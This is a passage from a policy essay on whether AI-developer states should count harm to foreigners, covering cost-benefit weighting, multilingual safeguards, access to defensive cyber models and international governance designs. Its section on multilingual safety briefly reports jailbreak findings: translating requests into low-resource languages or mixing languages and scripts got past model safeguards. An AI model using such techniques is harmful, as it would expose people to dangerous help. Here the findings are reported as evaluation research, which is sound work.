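A strict duty not to harm can also forbid a release that would pass a global cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the model is worth $60 billion to Americans and analysts value each life at $10 million. The 5,000 deaths count as a $50 billion loss, so the release passes even if foreigners' lives are given full weight. Miller would presumably forbid it because it violates foreigners' basic rights to benefit Americans. Singer, who judges actions by their consequences for everyone, might allow it if the gains really did more good than the deaths did harm.

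### Should everyone at risk have a say?

People in Nairobi might also complain that nobody asked them. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorists Fung and Gray point out that a democracy based on territory gives affected outsiders no democratic way to protect their interests.

The principle addresses the old problem that a country can't decide who may vote by holding a vote, because it would first have to know who may take part. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin considers including everyone whom the laws bind, but this would include foreigners too. It would also have odd results for AI safety. X's American managers could vote in Britain because British law binds them, while a hospital patient in Nairobi, whom SB 53 does not bind, would have no vote in California.

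Including everyone affected creates a different problem, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. If California forbids a release, the model harms nobody in Nairobi. Goodin concludes that the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything. This sounds less absurd for a model that could help start an epidemic than for a library's opening hours, but it is still impractical to have eight billion people vote on every safety filter.

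In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss giving people more voting weight the more a decision affects them. A patient in a hospital with obsolete software would then have more influence than a Norwegian who only wants a slightly better chatbot. But someone would have to measure these stakes before the vote, and they depend on probabilities that regulators can't estimate well. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like. That avoids an official measurement, but to use her votes well, a nurse in Nairobi would have to know which Californian decisions threatened her.

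Even a perfect worldwide vote might not protect the people most at risk. If the 40 countries with obsolete hospital systems had 5% of the world's population, everyone else could outvote them. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal world could have no limit on who may vote, but should still limit what voters may decide.

The principle is about who should decide, not whose harm counts, and it can be partly met without a vote. Goodin (2010) points out in *Global democracy* that countries limited their rulers' arbitrary power and made them accountable long before they gave everyone the vote. Requiring the American government to explain to Kenya why it had allowed a release would be a similar step.

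### Protecting people who have not asked for it

In October 1999 American health advisers withdrew their recommendation of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The vaccine had caused a dangerous bowel blockage in roughly one in 10,000 infants who received it, and the manufacturer took it off the market. The withdrawal was easy to defend in the United States, where the virus killed a few dozen children a year. Worldwide the virus killed hundreds of thousands a year, mostly in poor countries, where the vaccine would probably have saved far more children than it harmed. But officials in those countries found it hard to offer parents a vaccine that Americans had rejected as unsafe.

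A safety regulator can therefore hurt people abroad by being too strict. For example, a medical chatbot's mistakes might kill 5 of every 100,000 users. In Ohio, where most users could have seen a doctor, its good advice might save 2. In a Kenyan district with hardly any doctors, it might save 50. If an American regulator relied on the Ohio figures and blocked the chatbot everywhere, 45 more people would die in the district for every 100,000 who would have used it. The regulator would avoid this mistake by carefully counting the deaths and lives saved in every country.

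But better counting doesn't answer the complaint that the regulator has no mandate from Kenyans. Some of them may want a risky model even if its expected harm to their health exceeds the benefit, perhaps because it would help them earn more. Overruling adults for their own good is paternalism, which is harder to justify when the officials are foreigners whom those adults didn't elect and can't remove. Kenya's own government has a much better claim to decide whether Kenyans may use the chatbot. For contained harm, the developer state could respect that claim by making sure Kenya knows about the danger and letting its government decide.

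This objection applies mainly to users. A woman who asks the chatbot about a rash can accept the risk of bad advice if the company has told her about it honestly. But a patient on a ventilator may never have heard of the model that criminals use to attack the hospital, and has no way to refuse the risk. California does not need that patient's permission to stop a company from endangering them, because it is restraining the company and not overriding any choice the patient has made.

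Many people are both users and bystanders. Someone in Nairobi may want the chatbot for her business and still be at risk from a stranger who uses it to make a weapon. She can accept that risk for herself, but not for her neighbours. Her government can make some trade-offs for Kenya's whole population, as it does when it builds a fast road, but it can't accept the risk of an epidemic on behalf of people in Uganda.

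Withholding a model to protect bystanders is still a loss for the people who wanted it. If the only danger is a little more spam, their loss may well matter more. But a wish for better software seems unlikely to outweigh a serious risk of an epidemic. Regulators can often avoid the choice, since a filter that blocks help with nerve agents barely affects someone asking about a rash.

### Where the positions agree

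In the example of the 40 countries, one question is whether the American government may allow the release of a model that would lead to 5,000 deaths there. Another is whether the government must help replace the obsolete hospital systems if the danger comes from criminals with no connection to American models. These philosophers were not writing about frontier AI, so the answers in the table are inferences from their general views.

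| Position | May it allow the release? | Must it help to replace the systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel: shared institutions | No, because everyone has a claim to protection of basic rights | To some extent, if basic rights or extreme suffering are at stake |
| Miller: national ties | No, if allowing the release counts as harming; otherwise it may give Americans extra weight | Only weakly, and usually after duties of justice at home |
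| Goodin: division of labour | No | Yes, together with other states, if the 40 countries can't do it themselves |
| Singer: impartial concern | No, unless the release does more good than harm overall | Yes, if the money would do more good there than elsewhere |

The positions mostly agree that the developer state must protect people abroad from uncontained catastrophic harm. The main exception is that Miller allows a government to give its own people extra weight when it protects people from third parties, but that weight would have to be very large to change the result. Even if each foreign death counted for a tenth of an American one, 5,000 foreign deaths would count as 500, five times the limit of 100 in the earlier example.

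The choice of weight matters more for smaller dangers. A filter that costs $100 million and would save 20 lives in Kenya, again valued at $10 million each, is worth its cost if those lives count in full but not if they count for a tenth as much. To defend releasing the model without the filter, a regulator would have to show that doing so was more like keeping a vaccine at home than like letting smoke drift over a border.

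## Who bears the risk, and does a global count hide it?

The filter example valued each life at $10 million, wherever the person lived, but many cost-benefit analyses don't value lives equally. A regulator can give everyone in the world standing and still count a death in a poor country as a tenth of a death in a rich one, because the analysis adds up monetary values.

### How income gets into the value of a life

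Economists usually infer the value of a life, which they call the value of a statistical life, from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. Where incomes are a tenth as high, people might pay only $10 each, so the value falls to $1 million. In 1995, economists writing for the UN's climate panel used values for rich countries at least ten times those for poor ones, and delegates from India and elsewhere protested.

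Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two safety measures that cost the same. A network filter would prevent 20 deaths and $100 million of property damage in a country with an average income of $80,000. Testing models against obsolete hospital systems would prevent 100 deaths and $20 million of damage in a country with an average income of $8,000.

One way to correct for poverty is to give every life the same value. Another is to keep the income-scaled values and multiply each person's gains and losses by a distributional weight, which is larger for poorer people:

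*d* = (*Y* / *y*)^*η*

Here *y* is the person's income, *Y* is a reference income (here $80,000), and *η* describes how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A dollar counts the same for everyone if *η* is 0, and ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income if *η* is 1. The withdrawn 2023 version of Circular A-4 suggested an *η* of 1.4.

| Method | Network filter | Tests on obsolete systems | Preferred measure |
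|---|---|---|---|
| Income-scaled values | $300 million | $120 million | Network filter |
| Equal value of $10 million per life | $300 million | $1.02 billion | Tests |
| Distributional weights, *η* = 1 | $300 million | $1.2 billion | Tests |
| Distributional weights, *η* = 1.4 | $300 million | About $3 billion | Tests |

Under income scaling, the regulator picks the filter and lets 80 more people die. With distributional weights, the ranking changes once *η* passes about 0.4.

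Income scaling makes some sense when the people protected also pay. If Kenya's health ministry spent $5 million for each life it saved from cyberattacks, it would have to close clinics that save far more lives for the same money. But when an American company creates the danger and would pay for the safeguard, the victims' incomes are a bad guide to how much it should spend. Income scaling also makes it cheaper to endanger the poor. In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo that drew this conclusion about pollution. He later said the memo was ironic.

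Assigning every life the same value avoids that result, but somebody has to choose the value. At $1 million per life, the two measures tie at $120 million each. Valuing lives equally also doesn't change how property is counted, so a family's only market stall still counts for less than a rich man's second car.

Distributional weights also apply to property losses, but they depend on *η*, which is partly a moral judgement. If *η* is 1.4, a dollar lost in the poorer country counts about 25 times as much as one lost in the richer country. A rule that costs Americans $20 million and saves Kenyans $1 million would therefore pass, although the Kenyans would be much better off with the $20 million in cash. Economists often argue that, within a country, the government should redistribute money through taxes and choose its safety rules without weights. No such tax system covers both Ohio and Nairobi,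 so the Kenyans will probably never get the cash.

Weights based on national averages can also be badly wrong for individuals, since a Nairobi banker's loss would count 25 times as much as an Ohio pensioner's. Analysts who apply the weights to a $10 million value that is already the same for everyone would correct for poverty twice.

### Do safeguards hold in Swahili?

These choices matter most if the danger is greater in poorer countries. One reason to expect this is that companies train and test their safeguards mainly in English. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got past GPT-4's safeguards.

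The gap between English and other languages now looks smaller. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the EU and institutes or government offices from eight countries, including Kenya. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human reviewers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within about 10–15% of English. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

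The averages hide some weak spots. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts. In Swahili, the models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan user's protection depended heavily on which model she used.

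This evidence is useful but limited, because the institutes mostly analysed a single run in each language, had few reviewers, and tested models from 2024. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) supports the more hopeful reading, since it found that translation alone was not enough to get a harmful request past current safeguards. But Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that attackers can also mix languages within a prompt or write one language in another's script.

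Companies may also overestimate how well their safeguards work in other languages. Many testers use a second AI model to grade the answers because human reviewers are slow and expensive. In the joint test, the AI grader's ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 15% of answers in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. The grader often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

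A weak safeguard in Swahili doesn't necessarily endanger Swahili speakers more than anyone else. An attacker in Canada can translate a question about nerve agents into Swahili and translate the answer back, and the victims could be anywhere. The danger falls mainly on Swahili speakers when the language is part of the harm, as with incitement to violence, a scam call, or bad advice to a suicidal person. To know who bears the risk, a regulator therefore has to ask both how often the model fails in each language and what each failure would let somebody do.

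### Defences against hackers and epidemics

Differences in defences are easier to document. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, cites 2023 counts of 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in Nigeria, 57,269 in South Africa and 482,985 in the United States. That is roughly one for every 27,000 Nigerians, 1,100 South Africans and 700 Americans. The counts are old and probably too low for Africa today, but growth since then is unlikely to have closed a gap as wide as Nigeria's. A single figure for Africa would also hide large differences within the continent, because South Africa's ratio is much closer to that of the United States than to Nigeria's.

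*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the organisations most at risk as those with little funding and old systems, which face better-equipped attackers but can't adopt AI defences. A county hospital in Mississippi may fit that description better than a bank in Lagos.

The best evidence about who bears the risk of epidemics comes from COVID-19. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with about three-quarters in high-income countries. Access to vaccines would probably be similarly unequal in an epidemic that a model helped to start. But wealth and preparation don't guarantee safety. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in readiness for epidemics, and more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19.

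Regulators' capacity differs too. The opinion piece *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) discusses a scandal in South Africa, where officials had drafted policy with an AI tool that made things up. Moloto also writes that foreign companies hold 80–90% of the cloud infrastructure in four African countries and train officials there in AI regulation. A Kenyan official who received an urgent warning about a model might have to ask the model's seller what the warning meant. But Kenyan experts took part in the joint language test, and a Kenyan reviewer is likely to notice things in Swahili that a tester in London would miss.

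### Who received the defensive models first?

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release but wanted defenders to find the flaws before attackers did. The named launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, were all American. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations had access at first. In June the company added about 150 more in over 15 countries, which it did not name.

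Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, lists India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries. None is in Africa or Latin America. Since most members are unnamed, an organisation in Nairobi or São Paulo might have had access without anyone reporting it. But Gorsky's description of Africa as outside the programme fits the public record.

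In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that early access to Mythos improved firms' cyber defence. The study compared firms that had access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, adding about 36 per firm each month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, but the number of exploited flaws did not change.

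People outside the programme can still benefit from the partners' patches, unless their software is too old to receive them. Outside researchers, who earn bounties for finding flaws, also shifted their work away from the companies that had Mythos. Researchers who had worked only on those companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

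The exclusion of Chinese firms could indirectly affect Africans, because Huawei built about 70% of the continent's 4G networks, by Gorsky's estimate. If Huawei finds fewer of the flaws in its products than American competitors find in theirs, people in Addis Ababa may be less safe on their phones than people in Ohio. Mosk did not study attacks on African networks, so this is an inference.

Even countries that have access can lose it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* says the order came without notice and African governments learned of it from the news. Two weeks later the US government let some "trusted partners" have Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), and it lifted the suspension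 on 1 July. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that close ties with a major power don't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber tools to defenders it has approved. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reports that the specialised model completed 95% of advanced cyber requests in an internal test, while the standard model with its usual safeguards completed 1.5%. OpenAI's conditions include identity checks and monitoring. They do not mention nationality, but a small hospital with no security staff would still find them hard to meet.

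All this shows that some populations are less protected than others, but not that they are injured more. The actual harm Gorsky documents is mostly fraud. Deepfake incidents rose by more than 260% in a year in South Africa, and deepfakes made up nearly a tenth of fraud attempts in Kenya. Those figures count incidents and attempts, so they don't measure how much money people lost. Criminals can also make deepfakes without a frontier model.

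The larger danger is still only predicted. In June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Gorsky's case for urgency depends on that forecast, because African countries would need years to train enough defenders. Regulators can treat the difference in defences as established, but should treat a wave of attacks on poor countries as a serious possibility.

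### "Safety for whom?"

At the first international AI safety summit in 2023, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked whether the danger isn't existential for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes her question as a challenge to say whose safety is at stake. He argues that people who worry about human extinction answer "everyone", and that treating everyone as one abstract person hides groups who are already worse off. For example, biased hiring software harms women and racial minorities when it is working normally, though the average applicant may notice nothing.

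A count of deaths within a single country can have the same problem. Suppose officials expect a model to cause 100 deaths in a country of 300 million, 80 of them among the 15 million people who rely on poorly protected rural hospitals. Those people face a risk 76 times as high as everyone else's. Under a limit of 100 deaths, officials would treat this model the same as one whose risk was spread evenly.

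Defenders of a separate field for extreme risks can reply that extinction would kill rural patients and city bankers alike. The evidence on such risks is also so uncertain that it needs specialists. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They wanted to complement the work of bodies that study AI's broader effects, such as a UN scientific panel.

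This is a reasonable division of work if somebody with enough money and access does the other half. But it doesn't answer Wang's complaint for disasters short of extinction. An epidemic may threaten everybody, but a person's chance of surviving it depends on whether she can get a vaccine or a hospital bed and can afford to stay at home. Specialists in extreme risks therefore have their own reasons to ask "safety for whom?" They could break down each estimate of deaths by country, income and access to health care without taking on bias or copyright.

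### What does caution cost people elsewhere?

As with RotaShield, caution in rich states can hurt people in poor ones, here by delaying useful models. Suppose a new model would let clinics in poor countries save 2,000 more lives a year than they can with their current ones. Delaying it six months for extra testing would lead to 1,000 deaths. If the testing cut the chance of an attack that would kill 20,000 people by two percentage points, it would save 400 lives on average, so the delay would do more harm than good. If the testers could finish the same work in a month, the delay would lead to about 170 deaths, well below the 400 lives saved.

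The loss from delaying a new model should be measured against the models already available, since people can still use last year's. Many people wouldn't notice the delay at first. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some countries. Low use makes the immediate loss smaller, but that doesn't help a patient whose nurse would have used the new model.

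The same worry is stronger for defensive tools. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* argues that restricting access does not stop attackers from getting capable models, but denies them to defenders who were "not lucky enough to be selected". Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* agrees that restriction does more harm than good in the long run, and adds that it may push countries towards Chinese models.

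A Lawfare contributor sees more value in buying time, but only if governments and companies use it to get defences to organisations that can't afford them. The contributor compares restricted access to China's "zero Covid" policy. China kept the virus out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and many elderly people hadn't taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. Releasing Mythos to everyone in April would have helped the 40 countries' attackers as well as their hospitals. A better remedy would be to give more defenders access and pay for people who can install the fixes.

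Poor countries' own rules can also delay benefits. Some African governments might require AI companies to host their models locally, to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, warns that this would raise the cost of entering the market and could slow useful applications in health and farming. Local hosting also wouldn't fully protect these countries from another American suspension, because export controls can apply to an American company's servers abroad.

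### Three standards applied to one budget

Suppose three countries, one rich, one middle-income and one poor, have 100 million people each. Without further safeguards, experts expect attacks using a model to kill 250 people a year in the rich country, 300 in the middle-income country and 1,000 in the poor one. The developer state can require one of three measures, all at the same cost:

| Measure | Deaths in the rich country | Deaths in the middle-income country | Deaths in the poor country | Total |
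|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for attacks on modern networks | 40 | 60 | 500 | 600 |
| Weaker filter that also covers old systems | 100 | 250 | 290 | 640 |
| Replacing old systems in the poor country | 240 | 260 | 200 | 700 |

A regulator who wants the least total harm chooses the modern filter. This choice treats each death equally and saves the most people, but it leaves someone in the poor country more than 12 times as likely to die as someone in the rich one.

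A regulator that gives absolute priority to the worst-off would choose replacement, because it leaves the fewest deaths in the poor country, even though it leads to 100 more deaths in total than the modern filter. Absolute priority would require this choice even if replacement saved only one more person in the poor country and caused thousands of deaths elsewhere, which few people would accept. A more moderate version gives deaths in the poor country some extra weight. The weaker filter is best if each of those deaths counts one and a half times, and replacement is best if each counts twice.

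Suppose the regulator instead sets a minimum level of protection, under which no population may face more than three expected deaths per million people a year, or 300 in each of these countries. The modern filter fails because expected deaths in the poor country exceed that limit. The other two measures pass, and the regulator picks the weaker filter because it results in fewer total deaths. Under this standard, 40 more people are expected to die than with the modern filter, and somebody would have to justify that to the families in the other two countries.

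The best justification for the limit is the duty not to harm, which can rule out imposing a risk on one group even when doing so would lower the total. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, since nothing important changes between 299 deaths and 301. If no measure meets it, the regulator must either block the model, with the drawbacks of delay described above, or accept that the limit will be exceeded.

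Whether a model meets the minimum also depends on how the regulator divides people into populations. If all 290 deaths under the weaker filter occurred in one region of 10 million people in the poor country, the risk there would be 29 per million, even though the national figure would pass. Dividing people into ever smaller groups would eventually make every model fail, because somebody is always at unusually high risk. A sensible compromise would be to check groups that share a known vulnerability, such as patients in hospitals with obsolete software.

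A regulator who can't estimate deaths could apply the minimum to safeguards instead. In the joint language test, one model gave acceptable answers more than 80% of the time in every language, so it would have met an 80% minimum, while the other would have failed. A separate minimum for jailbreaks would be stricter and would catch a model that scored well overall but failed half of the jailbreak prompts in Swahili. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) raises the question of who gets early warning and access to evaluation, which a minimum might also cover. Promising to warn every affected government at the same time would cost a company very little and would not require anyone to put a price on a life.

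## How could national and international rules divide the work?

A company's promise to warn every affected government means little until those governments agree on what deserves a warning and who should receive it. Other rules don't need such agreement. For example, Kenya and Germany can set quite different rules for how a medical chatbot speaks to patients without causing problems for each other.

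*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) uses four factors to decide which rules countries should make together. The first is cross-border externalities, which are harms that fall on people in other countries, such as the patients in the Nairobi hospital. The second is regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves its work to a country with looser rules. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares this to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. The third is uneven governance capacity, which means some governments have far fewer people who can test a model or supervise a company. The fourth is interoperability, which means different countries' rules and technical standards work together. For instance, a label that marks an image as fake is little use if phones in the next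 country can't read it.

Bengio and colleagues use the same four factors in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Stephen Clare worked on both publications, so the overlap is not independent support. Dennis and colleagues apply the factors to nine policy areas:

| Policy area | What a rule might involve | Benefit of making it internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Data-centre companies check who rents large amounts of computing power | Strong |
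| Content provenance | Marks or records show whether AI made an image or a text | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Testers look for dangerous capabilities | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Governments collect and share reports of accidents and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Companies follow set procedures for finding and reducing dangers | Strong |
| Data privacy | Companies limit their use of personal information | Lower or mixed |
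| Data provenance | Companies record where their training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Governments control who receives advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Companies reduce unfair treatment of particular groups | Lower or mixed |

*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, a partner institute, recommends national rules or a lighter form of cooperation for the four areas at the bottom of the ranking. Most of the ranking is easy to believe. A report of one break-in helps every country that might suffer the next, whereas a test for caste bias matters in India but hardly at all in Norway. The low score for chips is more surprising because some of the most ambitious proposals for international control depend on them.

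The four factors show when governments have something to gain from working together, but not whose injuries a rule should count. A government has to decide that separately. Britain and Kenya could agree on identical tests while each counted only deaths among its own people, and California could decide by itself to count deaths everywhere.

International rules also have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues list lost sovereignty, slow negotiations, less freedom to fit rules to local conditions, and fewer regulatory experiments. One such experiment is under way in the United States, where California gives companies longer to report an incident than New York does. Within a few years, officials should be able to see whether the shorter deadline produces faster warnings or only less informative reports. A treaty that fixed one deadline for everyone in 2024 would have made that comparison impossible.

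### Four designs

Governments could divide the work in at least four ways.

| Design | Who enforces it | Whom it protects | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state protects its own people | Each national regulator | People whose government can control the products on sale | People with a weak regulator, and almost everyone when the harm is uncontained |
| Developer states count harm to everyone | The developer state's regulator and courts | People everywhere, from models built in those states | People harmed by models from other states |
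| States admit only models from certified countries | An international auditor, then market regulators in each member state | Mainly people in member states | People in countries that fail the audit, and victims of copied weights |
| A binding treaty or agency | International inspectors, with pressure from member states | People everywhere, from the dangers the treaty lists | People facing dangers that are not listed, or models from states outside the treaty |

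The first arrangement is close to what most countries do now. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between regulators, describes how it tends to develop. A government restricts conduct that it thinks harms its citizens. Companies either adapt their products or try to evade the rule, and the government then has to tolerate some evasion or extend its rules across borders. This arrangement keeps officials answerable to the people they protect, and it lets Kenya accept a chatbot that Germany forbids. It doesn't depend on rival states joining an agreement, but a state can profit by using looser rules to attract companies. Rules about local products also do little about uncontained harm, as Australia found when an agent entered its portal from abroad.

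A developer state that counts everyone deals with that objection at the source, and doesn't need a treaty to do so. California could amend SB 53 to specify that "people" means people anywhere. Congress could tell CAISI to test for attacks on computer systems that only poorer countries still use. Very few states would have to act, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes 64.5% of 2024's notable models to the United States and 24.2% to China. ("Notable" includes models that are famous or widely cited as well as the most capable, so the shares at the frontier may differ.)

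A rival country that kept counting only harm to its own people would save the cost of the extra safeguards and could release its models sooner. That advantage would be trivial if the safeguard were a cheap filter, but considerable if it were a six-month delay. I find it more troubling that people abroad would depend on officials they can't vote out. American administrations have switched between counting global and domestic damage from carbon emissions, and they could do the same with deaths from AI.

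### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and Reuel, 2023) proposes "jurisdictional certification", in which an international body would set minimum standards and audit countries, while each country would regulate its own companies. Member states would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. The body could make both measures conditions of certification, so a member that continued this trade would risk losing its own certificate.

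The import ban changes the calculation for a state that cares only about itself. In the earlier example of ten states, a state that adopted the safety measure was $200 million worse off. Suppose that its companies also earn $25 million a year in each of the other countries, and would lose that income in every member state if their own state had no certificate. With seven members, staying out loses $175 million, which is still less than the $200 million lost by joining. With eight, the losses are equal. The early members are the hardest to recruit, and the usual solution is an agreement that takes effect only after enough states have joined.

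A country with a huge home market has less to lose from the import ban. China's developers could earn most of their income from Chinese customers, so the threat to withhold chips would probably matter more to them. Haydn Belfield proposes using that threat in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certified system of frontier regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

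The United States already restricts China's access to chips, but it does so to preserve an American lead, and China can't lift the controls by passing a safety audit. On 16 November 2026 it tightened them further, including for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the best chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. He thinks Chinese chip-makers are probably many years behind. If they catch up, a certifying body will lose most of its power over China, the country it most needs to persuade.

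No such body exists yet. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that nobody has the capacity or authority to coordinate even the current efforts to make national rules compatible. It also predicts that countries that are good at getting others to recognise their standards will gain influence over other countries' standards.

The main objection is that the strongest members would write the test and the poorest countries would be the most likely to fail it. There is a precedent in finance. In 2024 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, put Kenya on its "grey list" of countries whose controls need improvement. An AI certifier could treat Kenya the same way for having too few inspectors. Start-ups in Nairobi would then lose foreign customers, even though none of them trains a frontier model. The certificate might not help Kenyan patients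 much either, because members could adopt a standard that counted only deaths in member states.

### An atomic energy agency for AI?

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, wants an international institution for AI and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, but its reactor safety standards are mostly advisory. An AI institution closely modeled on it might be strict about weapons but lenient about accidents such as the Medicare breach.

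*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would set a threshold of computing power for training models. Any developer training a model above it would have to submit to audits of the model, its security and the company's management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

A rival gains more by staying out of this design than out of any other. If every member paused for a year, a single outsider could overtake them in that time. Holdouts have been a problem for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a limited one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But about 190 countries did join, and very few of them have built nuclear weapons. Inspectors could find a giant AI data centre fairly easily, but they would have much more trouble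 finding somebody who was modifying copied model weights on rented computers.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at the history of other international bodies. They thought a central organisation would have advantages in political power and efficiency, but warned that it might be slow and brittle, and that strict rules tend to discourage countries from joining.

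One response is to keep the treaty narrow. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), identifies four dangers that worry governments of every kind: attacks on critical infrastructure, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It adds that a Chinese technical framework already uses about the same computing threshold to identify advanced models as the American and South Korean laws do. A common threshold therefore looks achievable, but similar documents don't show that governments are willing to accept inspectors.

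A narrow treaty could also leave out people whose danger no major power shares. The commentary bases its case for cooperation on outcomes that would be catastrophic for all the major powers at once, such as a pandemic. An attack on obsolete hospital systems in 40 poor countries would not meet that standard, so a treaty drafted to that standard might not protect the victims.

### Scope that follows the harm

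A government could also let a rule's scope depend on the kind of harm. Local rules would deal with contained harm, while the developer state would count people in every country when it assessed severe uncontained harm. In both cases, the developer state would make sure affected states heard about the danger. The earlier table of positions includes a version of this rule under "scope by kind of harm."

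This division is attractive because each government does what it is best placed to do, and no American official has to overrule Kenyans for their own good. The no-harm rule and most of the moral arguments also support roughly this division.

Local rules in the affected state may contain only part of a harm *h*. If they could prevent a share *c* of it, the developer state counts the remainder, (1 − *c*) × *h*.

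Much depends on whether "could prevent" means what a country could prevent with perfect enforcement or what it would prevent in practice. Suppose a faulty medical chatbot would kill 100 people in a country. A perfectly enforced ban would prevent every death, so under the first meaning *c* is 1 and the developer state counts none of them. But if the country has no official able to spot the fault, it may prevent only 30 deaths, and the other 70 people die. If the developer state counts those 70, it protects them, but it has to judge a foreign government's competence and may give that government less reason to improve.

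I think a duty to notify is the best solution. Once the affected government has had a clear warning and a fair chance to respond, the developer state can reasonably leave the decision to it. If nobody sent a warning, the developer state can't claim that local rules would have handled the problem. A warning is not enough if no one in the receiving ministry understands it, so the developer state should also offer its test results and help in reading them.

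Governments have made this kind of bargain before, for nuclear accidents. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish plant detected radiation two days later. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to promptly notify any country that radiation from an accident may reach. An equivalent for AI would need a deadline, a definition of an incident and a staffed contact point in every country. The GCSP commentary suggests a deadline of about 72 hours. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes the nuclear industry's event scale as a model for classifying AI risks in a way every country recognises. That scale has seven levels, so officials abroad can quickly tell a minor fault from a disaster.

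### The rule applied to four cases

Suppose clinics in 40 countries give medical advice through chatbots built on the same American model. The harm from bad advice is contained, and there is good reason to rely on local supervision as well as the developer's tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Another study found that training models to sound warm raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, including errors in medical advice, although their benchmark scores hardly changed. Nurses and patients may notice such faults first. But if Kenya's health ministry finds one and shuts down the chatbot, it protects only Kenyans, and the other 39 countries may keep using the faulty model. The duty to notify must therefore apply to affected states as well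 as developer states.

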